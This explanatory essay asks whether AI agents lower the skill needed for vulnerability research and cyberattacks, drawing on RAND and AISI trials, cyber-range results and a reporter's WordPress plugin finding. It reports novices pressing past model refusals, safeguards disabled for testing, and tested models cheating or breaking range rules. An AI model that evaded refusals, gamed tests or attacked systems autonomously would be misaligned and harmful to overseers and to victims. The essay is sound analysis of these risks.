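# Does AI lower the skill needed for security research and science?

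## The claim that AI lowers the skill barrier, and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that runs tools and commands over many steps to reach a goal. By 2026 people were using agents to look for security flaws in software, write and repair code, prove theorems and analyse laboratory data. These jobs normally take years of training. A common claim is that agents lower the skill barrier, which is the least training a person needs to complete a task to a given standard. On this view, work that nobody did because there were too few experts becomes feasible.

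One example comes from April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model one evening to find a flaw that would let an outsider run commands on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack the next morning. In *a reasoned take on mythos for security leaders*, the security firm Kudelski Security asked which programs the engineers had attacked, how many people had tried, and whether security experts had built the set-up they used.

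Those questions are easier to handle once the claim is in pieces. It has four steps:

1. Some valuable work goes undone because experts are scarce.
2. Agents can supply the missing expertise.
3. A person without that expertise can direct the agent and tell good output from bad.
4. Somebody then uses the output, for instance by installing a repair or accepting a finding.

All four conditions have to hold for any given piece of work. The overnight attack is decent evidence that an agent can supply expertise. It is weaker evidence that a beginner can judge the agent's output, because even a beginner can see whether an attack got into the machine. Whether anyone repaired the flaw is a separate question.

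Attackers benefit in the same way. A would-be intruder may also lack training, give the job to an agent and need to recognise a working result. But the intruder can use that result more easily because they don't need anyone's consent.

### Floor and ceiling, uplift and automation

People who claim that AI lowers the skill barrier often say that it "raises the floor", meaning that it improves what the least skilled people can achieve. The two phrases describe the same change, because when the least skilled people can achieve more, a given standard takes less skill to reach. "Raising the ceiling" means improving what the most skilled people can achieve.

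Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the pair to separate two ways of programming with AI. The occasion was a talk on 20 April 2026 at Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an investor's annual conference. "Vibe coding", a term Karpathy had coined the year before, means describing the software one wants and letting the model write it. According to Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, vibe coding raises the floor, since almost anyone can now make a program. "Agentic engineering" raises the ceiling: professionals coordinate fallible agents to go faster while remaining responsible for security and quality. (An AI model drafted the summary and Karpathy posted it after reading it through, but the edited transcript below it draws the same contrast.)

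A bug in one of Karpathy's own projects shows how AI-written code can still fail without an expert to check it. MenuGen was an app that turned a photograph of a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. Customers logged in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service, and the AI agent wrote code that credited each purchase by matching the two email addresses. Customers who used different addresses for the two, as many people do, would have paid and received nothing. The code looked plausible, and spotting the problem required knowing that a payment system should tie everything to a permanent user number.

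The floor and the ceiling can also rise together. Karpathy thinks the best agentic engineers gain far more than a tenfold speed-up. If he is right, beginners could improve a great deal and still fall further behind them.

Uplift is how much better a person does with AI than without it, measured against a comparison group. Automation means the AI does the task and the person only sets the goal. Suppose a hundred shop owners each have a website whose contact form leaks customers' addresses. Fifty test the form by hand with advice from a chatbot, and thirty of them find the leak. The other fifty test it without a chatbot, and ten find it. The uplift is 40 percentage points. Now suppose one owner types "check my site" and reads a correct report the next morning. This is automation, and the report would have been much the same whoever typed the request. A trial that measures uplift can badly understate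 what a beginner can get done through automation. Anthropic's engineers, who slept while the model worked, were much closer to automation.

### Software flaws and the people who fix them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, a photo viewer might use the width stated in an image file without checking it. A false width can then make the viewer write past the memory it set aside, and someone who sends such a file may be able to crash the program or take it over. The doctored photo is an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could fix the viewer do not know about it. Once it is public, it usually gets a CVE, an entry in the shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. A patch is a change to the code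 that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines where someone installs it.

Much of the world's software is open source, meaning anyone may read and reuse the code. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide what goes into it and fix its flaws. When a flaw is reported, maintainers first triage it, which means deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do first. Then they write a patch, test it and work out how to tell users. Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, writes in *Introducing Project Glasswing* (2026) that none of this work is what people have in mind when they start a project. His foundation supports many open source projects, and he hopes that AI will supply patches as well as reports. The foundation is also a partner in Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for putting Mythos Preview to defensive use, so Zemlin has an interest in the programme's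 success.

Finding and exploiting a flaw seems to be easier than finding and fixing it, according to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), and many systems cannot be patched or never are. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did with earlier bug-finding tools, but acknowledge that attackers could gain first. Aspen Digital concluded in *beyond model restrictions* that, since April, the new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair. That is a problem for the last step of the claim, and more expertise in finding flaws does not solve it.

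### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, engineers wrap the model in a program (a "scaffold" or "harness") that runs some of that text as commands. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. This repeats until some check succeeds or the agent ends the attempt.

Carlini and colleagues describe a typical run. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and give the model a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a security flaw. The agent reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and adds debugging code if the result is unclear. It then either reports that it found no flaw or produces a report with a demonstration exploit and steps to reproduce it. They then give the report to a fresh copy of the model,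 with a short prompt asking whether the flaw is real and whether it matters.

The claim depends heavily on whether a tool can check what the AI finds. For memory errors like the one in the photo viewer, an ordinary tool, AddressSanitizer, detects the illegal write and separates real flaws from imagined ones, so the user can know a flaw exists without understanding it. Kudelski Security points out that other kinds of flaw are harder to verify, and that the rate of false alarms determines how much expert work remains. Karpathy's general rule is that traditional software automates what people can specify, while language models automate what people can verify. Where no machine can verify the result, a person has to, and the third step of the claim is in question again.

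### Why expert attention was scarce

The first step in the argument is that valuable work goes undone for lack of experts. Thomas Ptacek, who was paid to find vulnerabilities for fifteen years, is unusually well placed to judge this in security. In the spring of 2026, Ptacek argued in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* that a "scarcity of elite attention" had been protecting most of the world's software.

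The argument starts with where flaws are found, which is seldom in the obviously sensitive parts of a program, such as the code that stores passwords. Researchers find them by following outside data through whatever obscure components handle it. At one time top exploit developers knew a remarkable amount about how computers draw fonts, because font code gave them a way into web browsers. Learning such things is tedious, and people would do it only for valuable, prestigious targets, which excluded routers, printers and hospital databases. Many of the components in these systems had never been tested even with a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program masses of random input and checks for crashes. A criminal who broke into one of these systems might collect a ransom, but a reliable attack on the Chrome browser was worth far more, so the best exploit developers did not bother with them. In Ptacek's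 view, every IT department's sense of acceptable risk implicitly depended on this lack of interest.

Agents reduce the effort needed to find and exploit flaws. Leading models have been trained on the documented types of flaw and vast amounts of source code, an agent can test whether an exploit works, and it can keep going through tedious work. Ptacek expects attackers to stop choosing targets and aim at everything, including equipment that someone has to drive to and restart by hand.

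The scarcity of security expertise kept both defenders and attackers from finding flaws that defenders would have wanted to fix. When expertise is easier to get, both groups can find them, so the effect on attackers can't be treated as a side issue.

Ptacek's essay is a forecast based on his experience and conversations with other researchers, including Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini. Some disagreed on the details. One, at a large vendor, thought layered defences would keep exploits difficult even after flaws became easy to find, and that the future still belonged to people who could use specialised analysis tools. Another doubted that agents could reproduce techniques that nobody has written down, a form of tacit knowledge. Ptacek grants that this may leave room for the very best humans, but replies that most exploits are not new science and that the most damaging finds tended to be the boring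 ones.

Wendy Nather, who had run security for a bank division and a state education agency, coined the phrase "security poverty line" for organisations that cannot afford an effective level of protection, and used a dentist's office as a test case. In Idoneous Security's *security poverty line and junk food* (2011), Nather describes a workplace with a single IT employee, who is too busy with breakdowns to maintain anything. Such organisations depend on outside suppliers and leave decisions about risk to them. The products these organisations can afford are mostly old and weak: firewalls, antivirus, and a scanner that lists problems they have no money to fix. Free software doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to know how to install and maintain it.

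Nather later named four things that such organisations lack, which Levy lists in *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line* as money, expertise, capability and influence. Capability means being in a position to act (nobody can secure a network that someone else runs), and influence means being able to make a supplier change its practices. Levy's company, Sophos, sells security services and says AI can erase the poverty line, though Levy also warns that better-equipped organisations may use AI to pull further ahead. Of the four, an AI agent most directly supplies expertise. A clinic that gets a very good list of flaws in its supplier's software may still be no better placed than Nather's dentist with the scanner. The clinic's insecurity also puts others at risk. Jisc reports from one of Nather's later talks that well-defended organisations can suffer from breaches at suppliers they didn't know they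 relied on.

### What earlier experiments found about weaker workers

The belief that AI helps the least skilled most predates today's agents and rests on experiments published between 2023 and 2025, with chat assistants that are now far out of date. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support workers as an AI assistant was rolled out to them in stages. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, 444 professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT, and again the weaker performers gained most. But the people in both studies already did the kind of work being tested, and narrowing the gap between them is a smaller change than letting an outsider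 do a specialist's job.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial outside the workplace that asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to read several documents and answer a boss's email about a business problem. Without AI, the more educated group led by 0.548 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). With AI, the lead shrank to 0.139. When everyone then answered questions unaided, less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, so they had done more than copy its answers. But the task needed no specialist knowledge, so the trial is limited evidence about finding software flaws.

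Other recent results give less support to the claim that AI levels differences in skill. At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found that the weakest service workers gained most from an assistant and that the top fifth got worse, apparently because it disrupted how they handled several chats at once. Among programmers the pattern reversed. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Generative AI gives seasoned developers the edge* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 160,000 developers in which novices used AI most but senior developers got nearly all the benefit. That study tracked real code contributions but did not assign the tools at random, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized trial. Cruces and colleagues note that in a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped the strong performers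 and hurt the weak ones.

*Verified, not generated* (2026) gives the best available explanation for the split. AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplies expertise the weaker ones lack, or when its output is reliably good. The gap widens when users must judge for themselves what to accept, as the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to when choosing which of the AI's open-ended advice to follow.

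It is less clear what kind of skill those decisions take. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model. Skill at drawing out, filtering and checking the model's answers predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or even lost ground. If the same holds in security, a beginner might learn to direct an agent without first learning security work. A mathematics experiment in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points the other way. ChatGPT lowered scores, particularly among the weaker participants, who struggled to spot its wrong answers.

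## A controlled trial of novices attempting cyberattacks, and its repeat with agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a randomised trial of how much AI helps non-experts attempt cyberattacks. RAND, a non-profit research organisation, ran the trial. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, reported that chatbots made little measurable difference. Four weeks later RAND published a second test, in which an AI agent solved all the same challenges quickly and cheaply.

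### The trial with chatbots

The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in security. RAND gave a random half of them access to AI. Everyone attempted capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking tasks where finding a hidden piece of text (the "flag") proves success. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions that added up to a complete attack.

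The AI group had eight hours and used leading models of the time as chatbots: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a chatbot, participants still have to ask a question, try the advice on the target themselves, make sense of what happens and ask again.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it. For technical participants, the difference was 5 points. The estimates of AI's effect on finishing a chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced gaps of that size.

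By a rough calculation, the trial was too small to show whether chatbots are useless to novices or a great help on easy attacks. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 40 with AI and 40 without, and about half of them finished the easiest chain. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 22 points either way, so an observed gain of 18 points would fit anything from slight harm to a gain of 40 points. The 13-point gap between the estimates for novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors of both. On the same assumptions, its margin would be about 31 points.

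Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences were not significant either, and they are harder to interpret because they include only people who finished. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the finishers in each group may differ. For example, if AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would make the AI group look slower.

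AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot gave people some basic skills, or enough encouragement to keep going, without making them much better at the later questions.

The models' safeguards also hindered the novices. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups to get past a refusal. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with AI as companies released it in 2025, and a model without safeguards might have helped more. Still, a trial of novices in a biology laboratory, with models from about the same time, also found no substantial gain.

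### The same challenges with an agent

For the second test, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model usage fees. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when processes hung.

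This study tested the agent without recruiting novices or including a comparison group, so the title's claim about novices is an inference, though a fairly safe one for these challenges. The main skills a user still needs are installing Claude Code and noticing when it has stalled. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some non-technical people would find the installation daunting, but point out that a chatbot can talk them through it.

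At least once, a model found a target that a different model had already partly broken into, and used that progress to save time and money. This makes the times and costs slightly harder to interpret, because not every run began with an untouched machine. Sperisen and colleagues take this as a warning about real systems where somebody has only partly cleaned up an earlier intrusion.

### Newer models, or a better way to use them?

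The second test used newer models and ran them as an agent that could act on the target directly. RAND didn't test the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots, so nobody can say how much of the jump came from either change.

Other measurements indicate how fast the models themselves were improving. AISI keeps a collection of self-contained hacking tasks and defines each task's length as the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. AISI uses a model's success rate across the collection to calculate its "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

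In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Over a year, the time horizon would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The AI safety research firm Lyptus Research separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months for the period since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus based its estimate on 291 tasks, and ten professional security experts took part in its testing.

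On AISI's faster trend, the tasks a model can manage would become about three times as long in the eight months from August 2025 to April 2026. That is a big improvement even without any change in how people use the model.

Letting a model work for longer also matters a great deal. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and testers usually cap how many a model may use. When Lyptus raised the cap for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Someone copying commands between a chat window and a terminal could hardly get through that much trial and error in eight hours. Neither comparison pits a chatbot against an agent, so they can't show how much each change contributed to RAND's result, but they make it likely that both did.

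Whether the newer models or the use of agents helped more makes no difference to a novice who gets both at once, but it matters to anyone hoping to limit misuse by restricting the newest models. If the main obstacle in 2025 was the person using the model, older models that are already widely available may be more dangerous as agents than they were as chatbots.

The trend is now hard to measure because the tests are too easy. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored well above the earlier trend lines, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

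### How uplift can be near zero when automation works

The two RAND results are compatible because they measure different things. The first trial measured uplift, the difference in success between the two groups. On the harder chains almost nobody in either group succeeded, so uplift was close to zero however good the chatbot's advice was. A novice could receive a correct explanation and still mistype a command, misread the error message or give up. An agent types the commands and reads the errors itself, so the novice's weaknesses no longer affect the result.

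If RAND repeated its trial and gave novices Claude Code, their success rate on the harder chains might rise enormously. People without AI would still score near zero, while most novices with the agent would succeed. Technical participants with the agent would do about as well as those novices, so the skill barrier on these tasks would nearly disappear.

One large contest gives a reason to be cautious about that prediction. The training company Hack The Box analysed 1,078 teams in a three-day capture-the-flag competition, 120 of which used AI agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that agents made experienced teams considerably more productive, while less-skilled teams did worse with them. This was not a randomised trial, and the weaker teams with agents may have differed from the weaker teams without them in other ways. Even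 so, the result counts against the view that access to an agent is enough. Difficulty checking the output can't fully explain it, since a flag is either right or wrong.

### Targets that do not fight back

RAND's targets were deliberately vulnerable, and nobody monitored them or tried to remove intruders. A real attacker may have no guarantee that a way in exists, and a clumsy attempt can set off an alarm. Sperisen and colleagues say future tests need active defenders, and that testing only attacks leaves out any help AI gives defenders.

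How much this weakens the result depends on the victim. A passive machine is a poor stand-in for a bank with a round-the-clock security team, but a much better one for Wendy Nather's dentist's office, where nobody has time for maintenance. Sperisen and colleagues think novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems already, or will be able to very soon. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes a real intruder with little skill who used agents to break into companies.

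AISI has tested agents on something closer to a real network, a cyber range, where an attacker has to move between many simulated machines. One of its ranges, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range in April 2026. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's second test, could handle every one of RAND's challenges but completed an average of only 16 steps on this larger network.

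Halfway was not a fixed limit, because the same model could get further with a larger computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on "The Last Ones" and on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

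Both ranges were easy in other ways. The attacker began with a foothold inside the network, there were no defenders, and actions that would set off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI then built a much harder range with help from the security company SpecterOps. "Zero Energy" took five months to build and imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for general business, administration and research, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on the machines that automatically blocks suspicious behaviour. The designers did not deliberately include a route through it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's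 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. The table gives AISI's results on all three ranges. The Zero Energy counts are from Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
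|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (later version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

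Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network's defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Typing the objective would have required no security knowledge, although AISI's staff had set up the machine the agent worked from.

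The result has important limits. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against helping with attacks. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems that should have been closed to them at the start, though they still had no passwords. One Windows protection was off because it didn't work well inside the simulation. No security team, human or AI, was there to respond. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

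The test may also understate the danger, because better tools around the model, a bigger budget or a person steering it could all improve the results. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, thought it possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Haigh added that the test did not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

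Scores on artificial ranges need some care to interpret. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and caught all of them sometimes taking shortcuts or doing things that the rules prohibited. A shortcut that depends on a quirk of the test makes the score too high, but one that depends on a weakness real networks share could also help an attacker.

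Tests on real products suggest that many security tasks are still too hard for AI models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones, and none in the top "elite" category. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded at 14% of the easy challenges and 17% of the hard ones.

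Safeguards, which slowed half of RAND's AI users, offer only temporary protection. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't monitor or refuse requests. In July 2026 AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks. Haigh expects open models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

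### What happens when somebody defends

A few researchers have put defenders into the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent attack simulated networks, first undefended and then defended by other AI agents. The defending agents could close weak points, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The researchers tested one defender at a bottleneck, one on every machine, and one with full control of all the machines.

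Without defenders, the attacker's success ranged from 41% on one group of networks to complete control of others. With defenders it fell to between 0% and 55%. On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none when the defenders used the best arrangement. In a military intelligence exercise, it went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. The defenders helped less in a simulated company, where the attack took three times as long and reached 45% fewer machines, but still reached many.

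These results are encouraging for defenders and are much stronger evidence than any test on a passive network, but the conditions favoured the defender. The attacker had only 60 minutes on the networks where it captured no flags, whereas the typical Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours. The military and company exercises had no time limit. The defender also had full control of every machine, while many real security teams have to avoid disrupting people's work.

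The choice of defending model mattered too. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried a smaller model that an organisation could run on its own premises. On the simpler networks, it protected the flags as well as Opus 4.6 did. On the simulated company, it spotted the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but then failed to change the compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Nather's dentist would need somebody to install such a defender, trust it with every machine in the office, and notice if it locked itself out.

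## A reporter's first software vulnerability, and what beginners learn

RAND's agent attacked deliberately vulnerable practice machines, but in late October 2026 Greg Otto, a reporter at the computer security news site CyberScoop, looked for a flaw in a real product. Otto admits to being better with words than code, but found, tested and reported a flaw in six hours with two free AI models (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*).

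### Six hours with two free models

Otto first needed a target. A flaw in abandoned software would matter to nobody, and thousands of researchers already study Linux. Otto also didn't want to break anything important and be investigated by the FBI. Google's Gemini Flash 3.8 suggested a popular, well-made tool that was complicated enough to hide a mistake. That led Otto to plugins, which add features to the website software WordPress and contain over 90% of its known vulnerabilities. Gemini recommended plugins that manage files, and Otto picked WPIDE, which lets a site's administrator edit files and run code from a web page. More than 40,000 sites use it.

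Otto then followed the AI's instructions to install WPIDE, open its code in an editor and search for the label "wp_ajax_". The label marks code that responds to certain requests from a browser. Otto didn't know that, and used the unfamiliar terms as a guide to where to look. The search turned up a lot of irrelevant code. The AI then explained that a "nonce" is a token that helps a site check that a request came from one of its own pages.

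The flaw was a cross-site request forgery. A browser normally attaches a user's login to every request it sends to a site, so an attacker's web page can make a logged-in administrator's browser send commands there. The site carries out these commands because it has no way to distinguish them from ones the administrator meant to send. This type of flaw is well documented, and GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists nearly 15,000 cases.

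A nonce blocks the attack because the attacker's page doesn't have the token. WPIDE checked for one only if the requested page's name was exactly "wpide", as Otto explains in a technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4 — CSRF Nonce Bypass Leading to Unauthenticated RCE (CVE-2026-124251)* (2026). Requests that named any of the plugin's seven other pages, such as "wpide#/snippets", skipped the check. The snippets feature runs small pieces of code as it saves them, so an attacker who got an administrator to open a malicious page could run any code on the site's server.

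In the test, a forged request made the server write a file containing the time. A second request 21 minutes later ran the stored code again and updated the file. Otto sent the finding to Patchstack, which handles reports of WordPress flaws and can issue CVEs. Patchstack confirmed the finding within 24 hours, and the flaw received a CVE with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. WPIDE's developers released a complete fix on 8 November, nine days after the report, and credited Otto.

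### What the reporter still had to supply

The AI narrowed down the targets, told Otto where to look and explained the concepts. A second free model, GLM-5.3-Flash, helped write the technical report. The models presumably also devised the test, since it required code that Otto would have struggled to write.

Otto judged what would be worth finding, took care not to do damage, and kept going without understanding much of the code. Some of this came from covering the security industry, and none of it was programming skill. For instance, Otto knew that criminals had exploited file-handling software on a large scale, and so could see that Gemini's suggestion was good.

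Otto already had good evidence that the flaw was real, because a file that appears on the server at the right moment is easy to interpret. Even so, Otto could rely on Patchstack's expert staff to confirm it and on the developers to fix it.

The target was also easier than its high rating suggests. WPIDE's developers had added the faulty check to fix a similar flaw that became public in July, so the plugin's weak spot was already on public record. WordPress plugins in general are unusually easy targets. Many of the more than one million plugins are the work of lone volunteers with no security budget. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* (2026) describes an AI system that found more than 300 critical zero-days in plugins in 72 hours, at about $20 each. Steven Yu of the security company TrendAI, who helped run the project, warned that other software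 might not give the same results at that price.

We also can't infer from Otto's success how often beginners succeed, because a reporter who spends six hours looking for a flaw and finds nothing probably doesn't publish an article about it.

### A student in a national competition

Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate who had no hacking experience and had taken a single university course on security. Over almost a year, the student used CAI, an open-source framework that lets a language model operate ordinary hacking tools. After some practice, the student solved four of the five tasks they attempted from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge, a capture-the-flag competition. Schachner and Wachter compared the student's times with those of 29 people who had tried the same competition.

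| Task | Official difficulty | Student with CAI | Average of earlier competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | Beginner | 7 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway | Easy | 1 hour | 0.8 hours |
| Nokia | Easy | 1 hour | 2.3 hours |
| KDF_Dream | Medium | Unsolved after 10 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Hard | 4 hours | 7.7 hours |

CorpoFeed took so long partly because CAI couldn't use a debugger properly, and the student had to work out a memory position by hand. On most tasks the student tried more approaches than the competitors did and spent less time on each.

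These are good results for a first attempt, but they are weak evidence about beginners in general. The student was studying computer science, had worked with computer systems for about six years, and was one of the paper's two authors. The competitors reported their own times, and only four did so for the hardest task. Most of them had also used AI in some form, so the comparison doesn't show what AI added. But CAI ran mostly on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which were much weaker than the models in RAND's agent test, and the same student might do far better now.

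The student's main difficulty beforehand was not knowing where to start. CAI helped by listing possible approaches and splitting the work into steps, much as chatbots helped RAND's novices with the early questions. Afterwards, the student said they could do beginner tasks alone, though perhaps not advanced ones.

### Most reports now involve AI

Otto's way of working is no longer unusual. Wordfence, a company that pays researchers for reports of WordPress flaws, began recording in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* puts the share at 16% in the first full week and about 66% by the spring of 2026. The researchers report their own AI use, but they have little reason to lie because Wordfence pays the same either way. The number of reports has risen by 453% since October 2025. WordPress' *The Core Security Initiative*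 (2026) also attributes much of the growth in the reports WordPress receives to AI, and checking them all is a serious burden for maintainers.

AI may not explain all of the growth in reports to Wordfence. The company now receives about 550 reports for every 100 it used to get, and a third of the 550, nearly 190, declare no use of AI. Either researchers are also submitting more reports without AI, or some don't mention that they used it.

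Wordfence's figures also don't separate beginners from experts. Experienced researchers use AI a great deal. In a survey by Bugcrowd (2026), which runs similar reward programmes, 82% of hackers used AI, and one of their main purposes was to learn faster. AI-assisted reporting is now normal, but it is unclear how many of the people doing it know as little as Otto did.

### Getting a result without learning the skill

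Even an expert can get a result from AI before understanding it. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a critical flaw in WordPress itself for about $25. The model spent perhaps four hours writing the most complicated part of the attack, and Kues told Security.NL's *Onderzoeker* that understanding it took far longer.

Kues had the background to work it out eventually. A randomised trial from Anthropic gives some reason to doubt that people who start with AI will acquire that background. In the trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

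The AI group learned less about how the code worked, scoring 50% on average while the other group scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when they check AI-written code. The AI group was about two minutes faster, which could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

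Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and found six ways of using the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
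| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations seems to have preserved learning without improving it much. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

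The participants already knew how to program. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The AI assistant was OpenAI's GPT-4o, an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because using an agent takes much less thought than working out what to ask a chatbot.

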